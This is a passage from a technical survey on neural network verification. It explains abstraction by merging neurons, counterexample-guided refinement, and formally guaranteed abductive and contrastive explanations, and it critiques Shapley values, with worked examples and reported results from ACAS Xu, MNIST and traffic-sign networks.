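Reading only the regions that contain real data would shorten the list. Gaines and Bi sampled 10,000 training points for each network, and these can occupy at most 10,000 regions, or about 0.1% of the 8 million in their longest searches. However, skipping the empty regions gives up the main advantage of a complete list, which is that it includes behaviour no sample has revealed, such as the ties in the running example.

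A program can search the full list for something specific, such as ties or regions where an output doesn't depend on a certain input. It can also merge regions that lead to the same decision, which reduces the running example to three cases: class 1, class 2 and tie. Even with the full list, someone must first decide what to look for or which differences to ignore.

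## Replacing a network with a smaller one that bounds it

A complete list of a network's regions includes many details that don't matter for a given question. An abstract network leaves out detail. It is a smaller network whose output is never below the original's, so any upper limit a verifier proves for the smaller network's output also holds for the original's. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds such networks by merging neurons, with the aim of faster verification. A small network with a proven relation to a large one might also help a reader understand the large one.

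The method assumes a network with a single output, but it can still be used to compare two outputs. For example, to check whether class 2 ever scores higher than class 1, we add an output that computes y2 − y1 and check whether it ever exceeds zero.

### Merging two neurons

Take a network N with two hidden neurons and two inputs between 0 and 1:

```
N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − 2x2) + 2·ReLU(3x1 − x2)
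```

To merge the neurons, we take the larger of their two incoming weights from each input and add their outgoing weights:

```
weight from x1:     max(1, 3)   = 3
weight from x2:     max(−2, −1) = −1
weight to output:   1 + 2       = 3

M(x1, x2) = 3·ReLU(3x1 − x2)
```

At (1, 1), N outputs 4 and M outputs 6. M's output is at least as large as N's everywhere in the square. When x1 and x2 are not negative, x1 ≤ 3x1 and −2x2 ≤ −x2, so x1 − 2x2 ≤ 3x1 − x2. ReLU preserves this order, so replacing N's first neuron with a copy of the second, which gives M, can't lower the output.

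The argument fails for negative inputs, because a larger weight then gives a smaller product. At (−1, −1), N outputs 1 and M outputs 0.

The condition always holds from the second hidden layer onwards, because each neuron's inputs are ReLU outputs, which are never negative. The first hidden layer receives the raw inputs, some of which can be negative, such as the relative heading in ACAS Xu. Elboher and colleagues state the bound for every input, but their explanation assumes that the incoming values are ReLU outputs. We can meet the condition in the first layer by subtracting from each input the lowest value in its range and adjusting the neurons' constants to compensate. The merged neuron then takes the larger of the two constants as well.

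### Sorting neurons by their effect

In the example, raising either neuron raises the output. In a deeper network, raising a neuron can push the output up along one path and down along another, so Elboher and colleagues first sort the neurons:

1. Split each hidden neuron into two copies with the same incoming weights. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the other keeps the negative ones.
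2. Work backwards from the output. If raising a copy would push the output up through some neurons in the next layer and down through others, split it again so that each new copy has only one effect.
3. Merge neurons only if they are in the same layer, have outgoing weights of the same sign and push the output in the same direction. Take the larger incoming weights if raising the neurons raises the output, and the smaller ones if it lowers the output. Add the outgoing weights in both cases.

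The splits don't change what the network computes, but they can quadruple the number of hidden neurons, from 300 to 1,200 in an ACAS Xu network. Merging as much as possible then leaves that network with at most four neurons per hidden layer, or 24 in total.

This method may not make a small network any smaller. In the running example with hidden neurons a, b, c and d, if the output is y1 = c − d, raising a raises y1 along both of its paths. But a's outgoing weights, 0.5 and −0.5, have opposite signs, so a splits in two, and b does too. The network grows from four hidden neurons to six, and no two are of the same kind.

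Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) found in *Abstraction and Refinement* that the signs of the outgoing weights don't matter as long as the neurons move the output in the same direction. Their version doesn't split a or b, and it at most doubles the size of any network.

### Checking, testing and splitting

Suppose we want to prove that N never exceeds 10 in the square. M's highest value there is 9, at (1, 0), so N never exceeds 10 either. If the limit is 8, the verifier returns (1, 0) as a counterexample for M. But N outputs only 7 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and we have to split the merged neuron, which in this small example gives back N. With a limit of 6, the same input would be a real counterexample.

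This procedure is an instance of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which engineers already used to verify other kinds of systems:

1. Merge neurons to build a small network.
2. Run the verifier on it. If the limit holds, it also holds for the original.
3. If the verifier returns a counterexample, run the original network on that input. If the original breaks the limit too, the claim is false.
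4. Otherwise, split one or more merged neurons and return to step 2.

Elboher and colleagues choose which neuron to split off by comparing each original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. They look for a large difference both in an incoming weight and in the neuron's value at the spurious counterexample. The loop terminates if every call to the verifier does, because enough splits restore the original function.

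Liu and colleagues show that the splits must follow a suitable order. Suppose neuron p feeds only r, and q feeds only s, both with weight 1. If we merge p with q first, the merged neuron feeds r and s with weight 1 each, and merging those two gives max(1, 1) = 1. If we merge r with s first, p and q each feed the result with weight 1, and merging them gives 1 + 1 = 2. Since the order of merging changes the network, undoing the merges in an arbitrary order may produce a network that no longer bounds the original. Their tool, NARv, records which steps depend on which and reverses a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

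### Whether the small network saves time

Elboher and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu with Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 20 hours per query. The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved.

| | Hand-written requirements (90 queries) | Local robustness (900 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
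| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of the final network (original: 310) | 385 | 104 |

With abstraction, the verifier answered most robustness queries much faster but solved 88 fewer overall. On the hand-written requirements, the final networks were larger on average than the original. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

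When Liu and colleagues reran the method on their own ACAS Xu robustness queries, its final networks averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in the original network. They attribute the increase to the initial fourfold split. These sizes are not directly comparable with those in the 2019 study, whose queries allowed larger changes to the input, but they show that an "abstract" network can be larger than the original.

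The two studies' results also differ on how far to merge at the start. Elboher and colleagues found it almost always faster to merge as much as possible and refine later. In the rerun, stopping once a sampled input broke the limit was faster and solved more queries.

### Freezing a neuron at its limit

NARv can also replace a neuron with a constant. If raising the neuron raises the output, the constant is an upper bound on the neuron's value over the input region, and otherwise it is a lower bound. In the example, ReLU(x1 − 2x2) is at most 1 in the square, so freezing it gives:

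```
F(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·ReLU(3x1 − x2)
```

At (1, 1), F outputs 5 and M outputs 6, so F is closer to N's output of 4. F's highest value in the square is 7, the same as N's, so F proves the limit of 8 that M could not. But F is worse at (0, 0), where it outputs 1 while N and M both output 0. NARv estimates how much accuracy each option loses and picks the one that loses less.

The constant is valid only in the region used to compute it. At (2, 0), outside the square, N outputs 14 but F outputs only 13. M outputs 18 and is still an upper bound there.

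On the ACAS Xu queries, NARv's final networks averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons, a reduction of 10% to 30%. The merging-only method took 13 to 28 times as long as NARv on average, depending on the size of the allowed change and how much it merged at the start.

Liu and colleagues also tried larger networks, with a limit of ten hours per query. On an MNIST network with 512 hidden neurons, where each pixel could vary by 0.05, Marabou solved 7 of 25 queries alone and 20 with NARv. On a CIFAR-10 network with 600 hidden neurons and a change of 0.003, it solved none of 12 alone and 7 with NARv. But for the easiest MNIST queries, abstraction increased the average time from 60 to 100 seconds. Liu and colleagues didn't test NARv with verifiers based on bound propagation, the approach behind the current competition winner, so these gains may not carry over to today's best tools.

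### Reusing work between refinements

After each refinement, the verifier normally starts again, even though the network has barely changed. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) shows how to reuse part of the earlier search. Suppose two neurons that raise the output have been merged, and the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with the merged neuron on. After the merged neuron is split, the verifier can skip the case where both original neurons are on. Any input that turns both on also turns the merged neuron on and gives the merged network at least as high an output, so a counterexample there would contradict the earlier result.

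The shortcut applies only when the two searches have made matching choices about the other neurons, and it requires changes inside the verifier. On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, it reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, partly because the bookkeeping took 82 seconds of an average running time of 885 seconds. The shortcut doesn't make the abstract networks smaller or more accurate.

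Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, instead adjust the limit to compensate for the error that merging introduces. Their example has one input x between 20 and 21:

| | Formula | Range of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x) | 680 to 714 |
| Merged | 7·ReLU(10x) | 1,400 to 1,470 |

The merged network's output always exceeds 800, even though the original's never does. Merging adds at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 to the output, so to prove the original's bound, it is enough to show that the merged network's output stays below 800 + 686 = 1,486, which it does.

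However, the calculation relies on knowing that the original never exceeds 714, which already proves the claim. The same problem arises in general. Let c be the limit, and let u and l be the computed upper bound on the original and lower bound on the merged network. The new limit is c + l − u. If u is at most c, the claim is proved without the merged network. If u is greater than c, the new limit is below l, so the merged network still exceeds it on every input and the adjustment removes no spurious counterexamples. As described, the adjustment can do no more than comparing u with c directly.

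The results fit this explanation. The new tool finished 397 ACAS Xu queries with the loosest bounds, the same number as the 2019 method, and 851 with tighter bounds. Over all their benchmarks, Cohen and colleagues report 2,674 finished queries compared with 1,618, and they credit the adjusted limits. However, much of the gain probably came from bounding the original network directly.

### Merging neurons that behave alike

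In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020) choose which neurons to merge by running the network on a set of inputs and grouping neurons in the same layer whose outputs are close. They keep one neuron from each group, leave its incoming weights unchanged, and add the other neurons' outgoing weights to its own.

This preserves accuracy well, especially in wide networks. They removed 5.7% of the neurons from a network with six layers of 50 neurons, and 61.7% from one with six layers of 1,000, while allowing accuracy on MNIST to fall by at most one percentage point. A verifier that timed out after an hour on the larger network finished in under 21 minutes on its reduced version, but the result applies only to the reduced network, which would have to replace the original.

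The reduced network's output can be lower than the original's. In the example, both neurons of N output zero whenever x1 = 0, so they would fall in one group if the data contained only such inputs. Keeping the first neuron would then give 3·ReLU(x1 − 2x2), which outputs 0 at (1, 1) instead of 4.

To transfer a proof from the reduced network to the original, Ashok and colleagues widen the verifier's bounds by the distance between each neuron and the one that replaced it. On a network with six layers of 300 neurons each, the verifier proved robustness for 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes without any reduction. With 14.7% of the neurons removed, they transferred proofs for 195 images in a total of 36 minutes. With 19.4% removed, the verifier proved the reduced network robust for 196 images, but none of the proofs transferred.

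Ashok and colleagues describe the transfer as sound, but they measure the distances only on the sampled inputs. Two neurons that agree on every sample can differ elsewhere in the region, and the widened bounds may then be too narrow.

Later methods measure similarity over the whole region. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) merges neurons with similar values for a given set of inputs, such as neurons for neighbouring pixels in a convolutional network. An interval added at each layer covers the error from merging, so the small network outputs a range that contains the original's output. In the example, replacing ReLU(x1 − 2x2) with its full range of 0 to 1 would put N between 2·ReLU(3x1 − x2) and that value plus 1. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this kind of reduction to help produce checkable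 proofs, which include a proof that the small network over-approximates the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses similar networks to speed up explanations of single decisions.

The methods therefore give different guarantees:

| Method | Relation to the original's output | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by effect | never lower | all inputs, if those to the first hidden layer are non-negative |
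| Freezing | never lower | the region used to compute the constants |
| Grouping by data | close, with an error bound | the sampled inputs |
| Merging with intervals | a range that contains it | the given input region |

Some verifiers that leave the network's structure unchanged now also use the refinement loop. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses spurious counterexamples to decide where branch and bound should split next, and reports smaller searches and shorter running times on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

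### A bound as a description

An abstract network only needs to be accurate enough to settle the query. If we freeze both neurons of N at their highest values in the square, 1 and 3, the network becomes the constant 1 + 2·3 = 7. This constant is the smallest possible network and proves that N never exceeds 8, but it doesn't show how the output depends on the inputs.

M keeps some of that dependence, but its error reaches 2.5 at (1, 0.5), where M outputs 7.5 and N outputs 5. Doubling both inputs doubles the error, so it keeps growing outside the square, though M remains a valid bound. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the merged network's output is about twice the original's throughout the region.

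The merged neurons are also hard to interpret. Each incoming weight is the largest or smallest in its group, so one merged neuron can combine weights from several original neurons and correspond to none of them. The method needs a single output, so a network built to compare "clear of conflict" with "weak left" doesn't show how ACAS Xu ranks the other three advisories.

A range that contains the original network's output is more useful because its width shows how far the small network can be from the original at each input. If the range is narrow throughout a region, the small network is a reliable substitute there. A surrogate of another type, such as a decision tree, needs the same kind of guarantee.

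## Explaining one decision with a guarantee

Abstract networks and lists of regions describe a network's behaviour over many inputs, but someone whose loan application is rejected usually cares about just one. They want to know which facts in the application decided the outcome and which changes would have reversed it.

A verifier can help answer both questions with a proof. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values guarantee the network's decision, however the other features vary within a stated domain. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the decision when only they vary. Gopinath and colleagues used a similar idea on ACAS Xu and found that the speeds of both aircraft don't affect the network's decision once the distance, angle and heading have particular values.

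### Two definitions

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced the first kind in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* and called it a "prime-implicant explanation". One of their examples is a classifier for university admissions that uses four yes/no features: whether the student has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam, and has good grades.

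The classifier admits a student who has all four features. It admits every student with work experience and good grades, and neither of these is enough alone, so the pair is an abductive explanation. No single change to the four features would lead to a rejection. But the classifier rejects a student who has neither work experience nor a pass in the exam, even with the other two features, so work experience and the exam pass form a contrastive explanation.

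To state this formally, let v be the input, D the domain, and κ(x) the decision on an input x:

```
abductive set X:    every x in D with xi = vi for all i in X
                    has κ(x) = κ(v)

contrastive set Y:  some x in D with xi = vi for all i outside Y
                    has κ(x) ≠ κ(v)
```

Both sets must also be minimal, meaning that the condition fails if we remove any feature from the set.

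Shih and colleagues first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoid that step by writing the model as a set of constraints and querying a solver directly. This works for neural networks and any other model that constraints can describe. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, add a corresponding definition of contrastive explanations.

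An abductive explanation is a rule with a precondition, like the mined properties in earlier sections. But its precondition fixes features at exact values, so it may cover few other inputs. A rule that fixes 500 pixels of an image probably applies to no other image in the dataset.

### Freeing one feature at a time

We can find abductive explanations with the same one-by-one procedure that shortened activation patterns, applied to input features instead of neurons. We start with every feature fixed at its value in the input, then free one feature at a time, letting it vary together with those already free. If the verifier finds that the decision can now change, we fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation. This takes one verifier call per feature.

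In the running example, the input (1, −1) belongs to class 1. Suppose x1 can range from 0 to 1 and x2 from −1 to 1. An input belongs to class 1 exactly when x2 is below both x1 and (3/7)x1. If we free x1 and keep x2 at −1, this condition always holds, so x1 can stay free. If we then free x2 as well, the verifier can return (1, 1), which belongs to class 2, so we have to fix x2 again. The explanation is "x2 = −1". Fixing x1 at 1 instead is not enough, because (1, 1) also has x1 = 1.

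The resulting explanation is always minimal. If the algorithm kept a feature t, it did so because the verifier found a counterexample that changed only t and features already freed. Those features are still free at the end, so the same counterexample would apply if we removed t from the final explanation. Removing other features along with t would also fail, because the counterexample is still allowed when more features are free.

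As with activation patterns, the result depends on the order in which we try to free the features. For the student with all four features, if we free work experience first, the other three still guarantee admission, but none of them can then be freed. The explanation is therefore a first application, a pass in the exam and good grades. If we instead start with the first application and the exam, we can free both, which leaves work experience and good grades as the explanation.

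Both answers are minimal, but only the second is as small as possible. Finding the smallest set is much harder, because failing to shorten one explanation does not rule out a smaller one made of completely different features. Ignatiev and colleagues note that the search can take exponentially many solver calls in the worst case. The problem is hard for a complexity class above NP.

### How each kind determines the other

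For example, a classifier might have three yes/no features and output 1 when "x1 and (x2 or x3)" is true. At the input (1, 1, 1), it outputs 1.

| Kind of explanation | Sets of features | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | x1 and either of the others guarantee a 1 |
| Contrastive | {1} and {2, 3} | setting x1 to 0, or both of the others to 0, gives a 0 |

A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one element from each of them. A set that hits both {1} and {2, 3} must contain 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, which are the abductive explanations. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of {1, 2} and {1, 3} are {1} and {2, 3}, the contrastive explanations.

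Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that this always holds, building on Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faults in the 1980s. If a set of fixed features contains no feature from some contrastive explanation, every feature in that explanation is free and the decision can change. Conversely, if a set of fixed features does not settle the decision, some counterexample changes only features outside the set. Those changed features include a contrastive explanation, so the set contains no feature from it. A set therefore settles the decision exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

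A feature therefore belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. Researchers call such a feature relevant to the decision and any other feature irrelevant.

The duality also gives a way to search for the smallest abductive explanation. In the example with three features, the search could go like this:

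1. Fix nothing. The solver returns (0, 0, 0), which changes all three features, so every explanation must contain at least one of them.
2. Fix x1. The solver returns (1, 0, 0), so every explanation must also contain 2 or 3.
3. Fix x2, which is now enough to hit both sets found so far. The solver returns (0, 1, 1), so every explanation must contain 1.
4. Fix x1 and x2. The solver finds no counterexample, and the search stops.

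Every explanation must include at least one feature from each set found so far, and no single feature is in all of them, so {1, 2} is as small as possible. Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice, and that this approach is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly.

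### How far the free features can move

An explanation depends on its domain. If x1 can go down to −2 in the running example, "x2 = −1" no longer guarantees the decision, because the scores tie at (−2, −1). The only abductive explanation then consists of both features. But if each feature can move by at most 0.5 from its value in the input, x1 stays positive and x2 stays negative, so the network always predicts class 1 and the explanation is the empty set.

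In the early work, free features could take any value in the input space. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, instead let each free pixel change by at most a chosen amount ε. For networks that output a number, they also let the output change by a small amount δ. They use the deletion algorithm above with Marabou as the verifier.

A smaller domain makes the proof easier but the claim weaker. An explanation proved for a large domain still guarantees the decision in any smaller domain inside it, although it may no longer be minimal there. An explanation proved only for a small domain may not hold in a larger one. For example, if VeriX leaves a pixel out of an explanation with ε = 5%, turning that pixel from black to white could still change the decision.

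An explanation can be empty. For one image of a 0, Wu and colleagues found that with ε = 1%, every pixel could vary at once without changing the decision. This means that the network is robust at that radius, not that it ignores all the pixels. We need a larger ε to learn which pixels it depends on. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the value of ε at which it becomes free, which shows several explanations at once.

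### Sizes and times in the original experiments

In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues explained the decisions of networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons on 12 datasets with 9 to 32 features. The table shows the averages for four of the datasets with the faster of their two solver types.

| Dataset | Features | Minimal set | Time | Smallest set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.6 | 0.13 s | 3.5 | 0.25 s |
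| Glass | 9 | 7.8 | 0.15 s | 7.7 | 0.29 s |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 0.06 s | 9.4 | 2.89 s |
| Backache | 32 | 19.3 | 0.85 s | unfinished | – |

"Unfinished" means the method could not explain every example in the dataset within 30 minutes, which happened for three datasets. On the other nine, the minimal sets contained an average of 58% of the features and the smallest sets 53%, so the harder search for the smallest sets removed few additional features.

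The voting dataset records how members of the US House of Representatives voted on 16 issues, and classifiers trained on it predict a member's party from those votes. Shih and colleagues had used nine votes to explain a Bayesian classifier's prediction for one member. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks and used three to five votes to explain each network's prediction for the same member. The two methods explained different classifiers, so the comparison does not show that either method finds shorter explanations, although Ignatiev and colleagues call their result impressive.

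On MNIST, they used networks with 15 or 20 hidden neurons that distinguished only two digits. A minimal explanation took 53 seconds on average to compute and contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500. They could not compute a smallest explanation for any image within an hour.

Wu and colleagues used VeriX to explain an MNIST network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and a small convolutional network that distinguishes ten types of traffic sign in 1,024-pixel images. VeriX frees the pixels in order of sensitivity, starting with those whose changes affect the network's confidence least.

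| Method | MNIST pixels | Time | Traffic-sign pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, by sensitivity | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| VeriX, faster verifier | 331 | 106 s | 385 | 858 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

VeriX used ε = 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on the traffic signs. Its MNIST explanations are far smaller than those from 2018, but the earlier ones let free pixels take any value, so much of the difference may come from the smaller range VeriX allows.

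The faster verifier, DeepPoly, computes bounds without splitting, and it sometimes can't determine whether a pixel matters. VeriX then keeps the pixel, so the explanation is still sound but may be larger than necessary. Using DeepPoly allowed Wu and colleagues to explain the decisions of much larger networks with ε = 3%. An explanation took an average of 31 minutes for an MNIST network with 50,960 ReLU neurons, and almost two and a half hours for a traffic-sign network with 106,416.

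The MNIST explanations include many black pixels from the background. In an image of a 2, for example, some of these pixels must stay dark for the network to rule out a 0 or a 3. A person looking for the important parts of the image would probably mark only the white strokes.

Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, using images from a camera on its wing. The explanations mostly follow the painted lines. With ε = 5%, Wu and colleagues conclude that modest changes, such as in brightness due to the weather, won't compromise taxiing. The proof does not support this, because it holds every pixel in the explanation fixed, and a change in brightness would affect those pixels too.

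VeriX also returns a counterexample for each pixel it keeps, without extra computation. Each counterexample is an image that shows one way to change the decision, but the set of pixels that changed is not always a contrastive explanation. The image may differ in many free pixels besides the one being tested, and some of those changes may be unnecessary.

### Unrealistic inputs, competing answers and cost

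When free features can take any value, the verifier may rely on inputs that could never occur. If a loan model uses age and years of employment, a counterexample might be a 20-year-old who has worked for 30 years. Wu and colleagues criticize the earlier methods for this and propose the small radius as a solution.

Such counterexamples harm abductive explanations less than contrastive ones. They can force unnecessary features into an abductive explanation, but its features still guarantee the decision for every realistic input in the domain. A contrastive explanation needs only one counterexample, and if that input is impossible, the explanation describes a change that no applicant could make.

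A small radius keeps the inputs close to a real one but excludes realistic changes. Two photographs of the same traffic sign can easily differ by more than 0.5% in most of their pixels. Another option is to restrict the free features to likely inputs. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) mentions recent work that takes the input distribution into account. The guarantee then depends on describing that distribution correctly.

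A second objection is that one decision can have many explanations. In their 2018 MNIST experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues tested pixels from the top left to the bottom right, and the explanations kept the lower part of the image because the algorithm reached those pixels last. They acknowledge that these explanations give no reasonable hint about why the image belongs to its class. Testing the pixels farthest from the centre first, or the dark pixels first, gave very different explanations for the same decision.

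They suggest listing several explanations or letting users state which features they prefer. Following a reviewer's suggestion, Wu and colleagues propose using an explanation's size as a rough guide to how trustworthy it is. On the first ten MNIST test images, the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation than any of 100 random orders. But each explanation is equally true of the network, and a smaller one may only be easier to read, not more trustworthy.

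When a decision has several explanations, a feature missing from one of them may still be relevant. In the example "x1 and (x2 or x3)", the explanation {1, 2} leaves out x3, but {1, 3} includes it. Wu and colleagues describe a skin-disease model whose explanation mentions only the patient's lesions, even though patients with similar lesions but different skin tones receive different diagnoses. If a proved explanation left out skin tone, then changing skin tone within the domain could not change that patient's diagnosis as long as the listed features kept their values. This would not show that skin tone is irrelevant to the diagnosis, because another explanation might include it.

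The third objection is running time. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input and uses it to identify the most influential features. Anchors searches for parts of the input that are almost enough to determine the decision. Both work on networks of any size because they only need to run the network on samples. VeriX took 19 times as long as LIME on MNIST and 109 times as long on the traffic signs.

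The usual argument for a guarantee is that an explanation without one can be wrong. Izza and colleagues point out that the same unsound explanation can fit both an approved loan and a declined one, in which case it explains neither. Wu and colleagues tested explanations from Anchors by keeping the selected parts of each image and replacing the rest with parts of other images. After 1,000 replacements per image, the decision had stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations.

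The same comparison lists VeriX at 100%, but this figure comes from the proof, which covers changes of at most 5% or 0.5%. The replacements used for Anchors can change pixels by far more. The experiment shows that Anchors explanations often fail, but it does not show that VeriX explanations would pass the same test.

Researchers have also tried to make explanations smaller and easier to compute. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) presents VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, and Izza and colleagues study explanations that determine the decision with high probability instead of certainty.

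### The dispute over Shapley values

Shapley values are among the most popular ways to rank features by importance, largely through SHAP, a tool that estimates them. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in the 1950s to divide a payoff among players. For a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, we start with every feature random and compute the average output. We then fix the features at their actual values, one by one, and record how much the average changes each time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from fixing it, taken over all possible orders.

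Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue that these values can mislead people about which features matter. Their example is a decision tree with four yes/no features, where the only abductive explanation is {2, 3, 4} and feature 1 is irrelevant. A simple rule with the same explanations shows how the problem arises. The rule outputs 1 if x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Changing x2, x3 or x4 alone makes it 1, but changing x1 never does, because the output is always 0 when x1 = 1.

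To find the Shapley value of x1, note that fixing x1 at 0 always doubles the average output. Before we fix x1, the average depends on how many of the other features we have already fixed at 0:

| Other features already fixed | Average before fixing x1 | Average after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

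Each case is equally likely in a random order, so the value of x1 is the average increase, 11/64, or about 0.17. The four values must add up to −3/16, the actual output minus the starting average. The other three features play identical roles, so each has a value of about −0.12. If we rank the features by the size of their values, x1 comes first even though it is irrelevant.

These values are exact, so a better approximation than SHAP's would not fix the problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives further cases, including relevant features with a value of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features, there are functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one.

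Shapley values could be defended on the grounds that they measure something other than whether a feature can change the decision. When the other features are unknown, learning that x1 = 0 makes an output of 1 more likely, and the positive value correctly reflects this. The sign also shows that x1 pushes away from the actual output of 0, so the ranking misleads mainly people who look only at the size of the values. But the defence fails for anyone who takes the top-ranked feature to be the one that could change the decision, because they would wrongly choose x1.

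Relevance is also a crude measure. A feature is either relevant or not, so one that can change the decision in a single very unusual case counts the same as one that can change it in almost every case. And because relevance depends on which inputs the domain includes, an unrealistic counterexample can make a feature relevant.

There is also evidence that the two approaches often agree. In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues report a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's results in their experiments. This is compatible with the later proofs, which show that misleading cases exist but not how common they are in trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists identifying the functions with these problems as a direction for further research.

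## Making guaranteed explanations fast enough to use

The deletion algorithm needs one verifier query per feature, or 784 queries for an MNIST image and 1,024 for a 32 × 32 colour photograph, even if we treat each pixel as a single feature. Each query is NP-hard in the worst case, and later ones tend to be harder because more features can vary. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for VeriX on two convolutional networks with only 20 ReLU neurons each. An explanation took seven minutes on average for a handwritten digit and 32 minutes for a traffic sign.

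### Explaining a smaller network first

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues run the queries on an abstract network that outputs, for each class, a range containing the original network's score. A set of fixed features is sufficient for the abstract network if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. Because the original network's scores lie within these ranges, the same set is also sufficient for the original.

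An explanation that is sufficient for the original network may not be sufficient for the abstract one. In the running example, take the input (1, −1) and let x1 range from 0 to 4 and x2 from −1 to 1. Fixing x2 at −1 guarantees class 1 in the original network, as it did with the smaller range for x1. Now suppose the abstract network replaces neuron b with its range. With x2 fixed, a equals x1 + 1 and b runs from 0 to 3. At x1 = 0, the lowest value of 0.5a − 0.2b is therefore 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the check fails. In the original network, b equals 3 only when x1 is 4, but the abstract network allows b to be 3 at any x1. The search would therefore keep both x1 and x2, which is a sufficient explanation for the original network but not a minimal one.

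Bassan and colleagues fix this with refinement, using the same loop as other abstraction methods. They keep the feature in the explanation if the counterexample is real, and otherwise restore some of the merged neurons and repeat the query. They start with 10% of the neurons and add 10% more at each step. At 100% they have restored the original network, so with enough time they reach the same minimal explanation as the deletion algorithm.

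This reduced the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on an MNIST network with 200 neurons per layer, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on a traffic-sign network. After 100 seconds on MNIST, the explanations had 204 pixels with abstraction and 409 without. Both searches would eventually give the same result, so the difference reflects only their progress by then. If a search is stopped early, its explanation is still sufficient but not guaranteed to be minimal. On a language benchmark with few nonlinear neurons, abstraction saved almost no time.

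### Freeing many features together

We can't speed up the search by testing every feature separately and freeing all the ones that pass. For the classifier "x1 and (x2 or x3)" at the input (1, 1, 1), changing x2 alone or x3 alone leaves the output at 1, but changing both makes it 0.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear bounds to account for such combinations. The running example already has a suitable bound, since the network predicts class 1 wherever 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.2 is positive in the square from −1 to 1. This expression equals 0.8 at (1, −1), so we can free features as long as their combined changes lower it by less than 0.8. Letting x1 fall to 0 lowers it by at most 0.4, and letting x2 rise to 1 lowers it by at most 1.2. We can therefore free x1 but not x2, which gives the explanation "x2 = −1" from one calculation. If each feature could move by only 0.5 within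 the square, the reductions would be at most 0.2 and 0.3, and we could free both at once because they total only 0.5.

With ten classes there are nine budgets, one for each rival class, and freeing a feature uses up part of each. Finding the largest set of features that can be freed within all nine is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. FAME approximates the solution by repeatedly freeing the feature whose largest share of any one budget is smallest. In a single round, its explanations were on average at most about nine pixels larger than an exact solver's and took roughly a tenth of the time.

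The bounds become looser as more pixels vary, and if the whole image can vary, there may be no budget left. FAME therefore computes bounds for inputs in which at most m pixels change, frees a batch of up to m pixels, and repeats the calculation with that batch free. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time, still using bounds.

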